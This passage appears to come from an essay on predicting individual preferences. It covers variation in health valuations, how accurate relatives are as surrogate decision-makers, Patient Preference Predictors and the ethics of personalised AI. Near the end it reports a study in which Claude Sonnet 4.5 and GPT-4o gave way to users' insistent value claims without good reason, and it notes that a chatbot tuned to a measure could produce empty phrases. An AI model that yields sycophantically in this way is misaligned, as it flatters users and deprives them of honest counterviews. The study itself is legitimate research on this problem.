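Real people differ in the same way. Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, built personal value sets for 874 people, who each took about nine minutes to answer. On average, participants valued the worst health state at −0.37, which is worse than being dead, but 39 per cent preferred it to being dead. The standard deviation of the values was 0.22 for slight problems on all five dimensions of health and 0.83 for extreme problems on all five, so the average describes individuals least well for the most severe states, where decisions are most serious. In the 2022 pilot of 50 people, values for the worst state ranged from −3.2 to 0.7.

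Age, sex, education, income, religion, children and experience of illness together explained only 7.8 per cent of the differences between people's value sets. Even that overstates their effect, because the analysis used 41 group indicators, and 41 random ones would explain about 4.7 per cent. Country may matter more. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) interviewed 60 South Africans for *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, and only 38 per cent preferred being dead to the worst state, compared with 61 per cent in the British survey.

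However, much of the spread between individuals may come from people answering inconsistently. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) had 220 Germans complete a similar survey twice, two weeks apart. This survey covered nine dimensions instead of five, which may have made it harder.

| What they compared | Result |
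|---|---|
| Choice between the worst state and being dead | 83% chose the same both times |
| Most important dimension | 42% chose the same both times |
| A person's ranking of all health states | Correlation of .26 |
| Number placing the worst state on the scale | Intraclass correlation of .12 |
| Average loss of value across people | Typical change of 0.004 |

The averages were almost unchanged, while most of the personal numbers were too unstable to use. But people were fairly consistent about whether the worst state was better or worse than being dead. By the same calculation as for the chatbot choices, people who repeat a two-way choice 83 per cent of the time give their usual answer about 90 per cent of the time. So a personal model of health values might work better if it used several such choices instead of sliders. Interviews might also help, since the original version encouraged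 people to explain and revise their answers.

The British survey gives only some of the four numbers. The personal value sets predicted 78.5 per cent of the choices the researchers had set aside. Schneider and colleagues cite other studies in which about 70 per cent of people gave the same answer when a choice was repeated, which would put the ceiling on accuracy near 82 per cent. The German figure would put it nearer 90. The researchers don't report how often the average value set predicted the same choices, so the gain from personalising is unknown. They also couldn't identify a badly served tenth of people with only three choices per person. The value sets were wrong about at least two of the three choices for 14 per cent of people, but chance alone would produce about 12 per cent.

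### Predicting for patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of how well this works. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined emergencies, and relatives or other chosen representatives guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked the representative or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

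A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), found a similar median agreement of 71 per cent. Some of its studies did find that discussion helped, so the evidence on this is mixed.

Even high agreement may not show that relatives know the patient well. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* found 76.5 per cent agreement among 200 pairs, but kappas between −0.02 and 0.18. Its tables let readers compare the relatives' predictions with a shared rule that always predicts the patients' most common answer.

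| Decision about stroke treatment | Relatives correct | Always predicting the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Ordinary clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The rule has a slight advantage because the same patients' answers determined which answer was most common. Still, relatives did worse than a rule that used no information about the individual.

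*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule drawn from earlier surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. These cases were easier than those in the full review, which is probably why relatives did better than the 68 per cent reported there.

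That rule is a shared model, and like other shared models it is wrong about people who differ from the majority. In one survey the researchers cite, 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so the rule would be wrong about all of the others.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to age, sex, religion, education and other characteristics, then estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want (*From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, 2026). Research on health values suggests that these characteristics might add little to the simple rule, though religion may matter more for decisions about dying.

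*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on the individual patient's data instead, which could include their social media posts. Their 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, still described the predictor as something to be built. Researchers could test it by having it predict healthy people's treatment choices and comparing its accuracy with that of the simple rule and of the people's relatives.

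### Accuracy and a person's own reasons

Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They would count it as strong evidence that he would refuse antibiotics if 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse them in his condition. Critics object that this statistic isn't his reason for refusing. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) sets out the objection that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values, and that relying on correlations with race, age or class threatens his autonomy.

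Defenders of prediction can reply that the patient also had an interest in getting the treatment he wanted, and that relatives are wrong about what a patient would want about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues try to answer the objection by using the patient's own data. This only partly works, because a model could base its prediction on a habit of phrasing that happens to correlate with refusing treatment. A prediction based on what the patient wrote about dependence or pain comes closer to his reasons.

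The objection is strongest against demographic predictors, which also add the least accuracy. The simple rule was as accurate as relatives without using race, sex or education. If demographic facts improve accuracy by only a point or two, that does little to justify the insult to patients of having their treatment decided by such facts.

People may also care more about who decides than about what is decided. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a tool that predicts what a patient would choose, but a common view was that relatives should control how doctors use it. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. Interviewees also feared that hospitals would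 use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in advance whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. This addresses both concerns, but only for people who do so. For everyone else, the safest use of a predictor seems to be showing its prediction to relatives and letting them decide.

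### Equal treatment and individual fit

The case for one national value set is strongest when people share a budget. If NICE used each patient's own values, curing someone of the worst state for a year would count as 4.2 QALYs for the person in the 2022 pilot who valued that state at −3.2, and 0.3 for the person who valued it at 0.7. The same cure would justify spending 14 times as much on one patient as on the other, even though people barely reproduce their values two weeks later. Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, argues that the national value set is a major instrument of democratic participation as well as a statistical definition of health.

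However, people with very low values pull the mean further than others do. Schneider and colleagues mention two remedies, limiting negative values to −1 and using the median.

A personal prediction for Daniel does not disadvantage Ruth, so this argument is weak for advice software. Equal treatment may even favour personalising, because the shared model in the worked case is right 45 per cent of the time for some users and 73 per cent for the rest. However, *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalisation may mainly benefit people who are comfortable with technology. An app that needs 25 careful answers could exclude the users who find long questionnaires hardest.

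### Whether a person's answer is final

The answers given by the Germans in the retest were often poor evidence of what they valued. Most named a different top priority two weeks later, and about a fifth gave illogical ratings in each round, such as rating severe problems as better than mild ones. So if Daniel says that card games spoil his evenings, it may be reasonable for software to move its estimate towards what other people say, even if that seems presumptuous.

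Moolla and colleagues point out that patients may also come to judge health differently as they live with a disease. What someone wrote when healthy may therefore be a poor guide to what they would want once ill, and philosophers and families can disagree about which view should count.

Predicting a judgement should be kept separate from deciding what to do. A model can treat Daniel's answers as fallible when it estimates how he will feel next Friday, because that makes the estimate more accurate. If he then says he doesn't want to go, the software should accept that, even if the model predicts that he would enjoy himself. It could show him the prediction once, but the decision is his. Similarly, Shalowitz and colleagues would use a predictor for patients only when the patient's own wishes are unknown.

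### What accuracy leaves out

A model can score well on all four numbers and still harm people. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) list risks to individuals and society from personalising language models, including loss of privacy and reinforced bias. They discuss these risks again in a 2024 article, which *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* cites when warning of unequal access, echo chambers and a more divided public.

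Reinforced bias can arise even in advice about evenings out. If an app wrongly infers that Daniel dislikes company and suggests only quiet nights, it will collect no answers that could correct the mistake. Occasionally suggesting something different would help. Privacy is harder to protect, because the answers that best distinguish one person from another are also the most revealing. This is a reason to stop asking questions once accuracy levels off, and to keep the answers on the user's device where possible. Kirk and colleagues propose letting people personalise models within limits set by governments and the organisations that run the models.

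In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) warn that a chatbot that adapts to each user may reflect the full range of opinion across its users while each one hears only agreement. They argue that a chatbot should present its view as one among several, point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only when the user gives it a reason.

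One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 short conversations and GPT-4o on 100. In each, a user made a claim that involved values, then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude moved towards the user 73 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 81 per cent. Independent raters judged that only 18 per cent of Claude's changes of position and 11 per cent of GPT-4o's were made for a good reason. The models gave way most on personal relationships and work, and least on factual disputes.

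The study is small, both models are now old, and some features of the design made the results look worse. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user wasn't always a fault, and the raters had to count unclear cases as giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that people can disagree about what counts as a good reason. They also warn that a chatbot trained to score well on their measure could produce empty phrases about how opinions differ.

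Their argument applies more to some questions than to others. If Daniel asks whether he would enjoy the card evening, the answer should depend on him, not on whether Ruth enjoys it. If he asks whether his friends were wrong to play for money, other people's views matter, and an app that just agreed with him would hide them. Even for the first question, the app could show how it adjusted its answer by telling him that most people enjoy evenings like this, but that he has disliked the last three competitive ones.
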